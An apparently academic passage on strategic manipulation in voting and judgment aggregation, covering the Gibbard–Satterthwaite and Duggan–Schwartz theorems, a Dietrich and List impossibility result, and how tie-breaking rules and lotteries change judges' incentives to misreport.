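In voting, the basic result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With three or more alternatives, a resolute rule that can elect every alternative and never rewards a false ballot must be a dictatorship. The theorem covers only resolute rules, which is a serious limitation because, as Endriss (2023) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, no natural voting rule is resolute without a tie-breaker.

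Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, extend the theorem to irresolute rules without assuming that voters agree about how ties will be resolved. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each is the sole winner in some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by a false ballot, then there is a voter, called a *weak dictator*, whose favourite is always among the winners.

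An anonymous rule can satisfy these conditions if it is irresolute, but not if it is resolute. If one voter is a weak dictator under an anonymous rule, so is every other voter, because exchanging ballots cannot change the result. The winners must therefore always include each voter's favourite. The rule that elects exactly the alternatives that at least one voter ranks first meets all the conditions, but it produces a tie between x and y even when 99 voters rank x first and only one ranks y first.

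A group can do the same with judgments by returning every judgment set that somebody holds. An optimist's own judgment set is always among the outcomes, so she cannot gain by lying. A pessimist's lie can remove only her own judgment set, which is the best outcome for her, so it never improves the worst outcome. The rule is anonymous and all its outcomes are rational, but it returns more than one judgment set unless everyone holds the same one.

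### Manipulation and anonymity in judgment aggregation

Dietrich and List (2026) prove an impossibility theorem that covers numerical estimates as well as yes-or-no judgments. They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group on an issue can move the group's answer towards her own by misreporting her judgment on any issue. This definition does not depend on whether she prefers one whole outcome to another. Averaging is manipulable, for instance, because a judge who finds the average award too low can raise it by exaggerating her figure.

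*Suppose some minimal inconsistency involves three or more issues. Then no resolute rule that accepts every profile of rational judgments and always returns a rational outcome is anonymous, pairwise neutral and non-manipulable.*

*Pairwise neutrality* applies when everyone holds one of two judgment sets. If one set wins when a certain coalition holds it and everyone else holds the other, then the other set must win when the two groups swap judgment sets. The proof first shows that a non-manipulable rule must decide each issue separately and must keep its outcome when another person adopts that outcome. An impossibility theorem similar to List and Pettit's then excludes the remaining rules.

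A dictatorship meets every condition except anonymity, and the unanimity rule meets every condition except pairwise neutrality. Under the unanimity rule, one judge who rejects everything prevails against two who accept everything, but one who accepts everything loses to two who reject everything.

With an odd number of judges, the median rule is anonymous and pairwise neutral, because the larger side wins outright when there are only two views. All its anonymous resolute refinements are therefore manipulable in Dietrich and List's sense. This is compatible with the result for three judges with Hamming preferences, because a judge who moves the court towards her view on one question may lose as much on another. The theorem is more worrying for courts, where the verdict usually matters most, than for groups whose members care equally about every question.

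### What happens when somebody breaks the tie

In voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that an anonymous group loses the protection that ties provide against misreporting if it then picks a winner by a fixed method. Suppose the group elects every alternative that somebody ranks first, and breaks ties in the order x, y, z. One voter ranks z above x above y, and the other ranks y first. If both vote honestly, y and z tie, and y wins. If the first voter pretends to rank x first, x and y tie, and x wins, which she prefers to y. Without the tie-break, this lie would help neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

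The same can happen in a court of five. Two judges accept everything, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the fifth rejects everything. The median rule returns a three-way tie between accepting everything, accepting only p and accepting only q. Suppose the court breaks ties in favour of the defendant, except where this would mean choosing arbitrarily between p and q. That exception applies here, so the court accepts everything, and the fifth judge disagrees with it on all three questions. If she instead reports that she accepts only p, accepting everything ties with accepting only p. The court no longer has to choose arbitrarily between p and q, so it accepts only p and clears the defendant, and she disagrees with it only on p. Without the tie-break, misreporting would have improved neither her best nor her worst outcome. Breaking ties by a fixed order of judgment sets would also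 have removed her incentive to misreport in this case.

Even for a single quantity, the tie-breaking method can affect whether a judge gains by lying. In the earlier example with awards of £1,000, £2,000, £4,000 and £5,000, nobody can gain by lying when the court takes the lower of the two middle figures. If it takes their midpoint, the judge who favours £4,000 can raise the award from £3,000 to £3,500 by reporting £5,000.

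A lottery can remove the incentive to misreport if it selects a judge instead of a tied outcome. If the court adopts the judgment set of a judge drawn at random, each judge's report matters only when she is drawn, so she should report her true view. Every judge has the same chance of being drawn, but the court may adopt a view that only one judge holds.

Returning ties therefore prevents some manipulation, but only while the ties remain unbroken, and it doesn't prevent lies that benefit the liar without a tie. In judgment aggregation, it is still unclear how much an anonymous group must leave tied to prevent manipulation. Duggan and Schwartz's theorem is about electing winners, Dietrich and List's covers only resolute rules, and Botan and Endriss's gives no guarantee when the majority outcome is inconsistent both before and after the lie.
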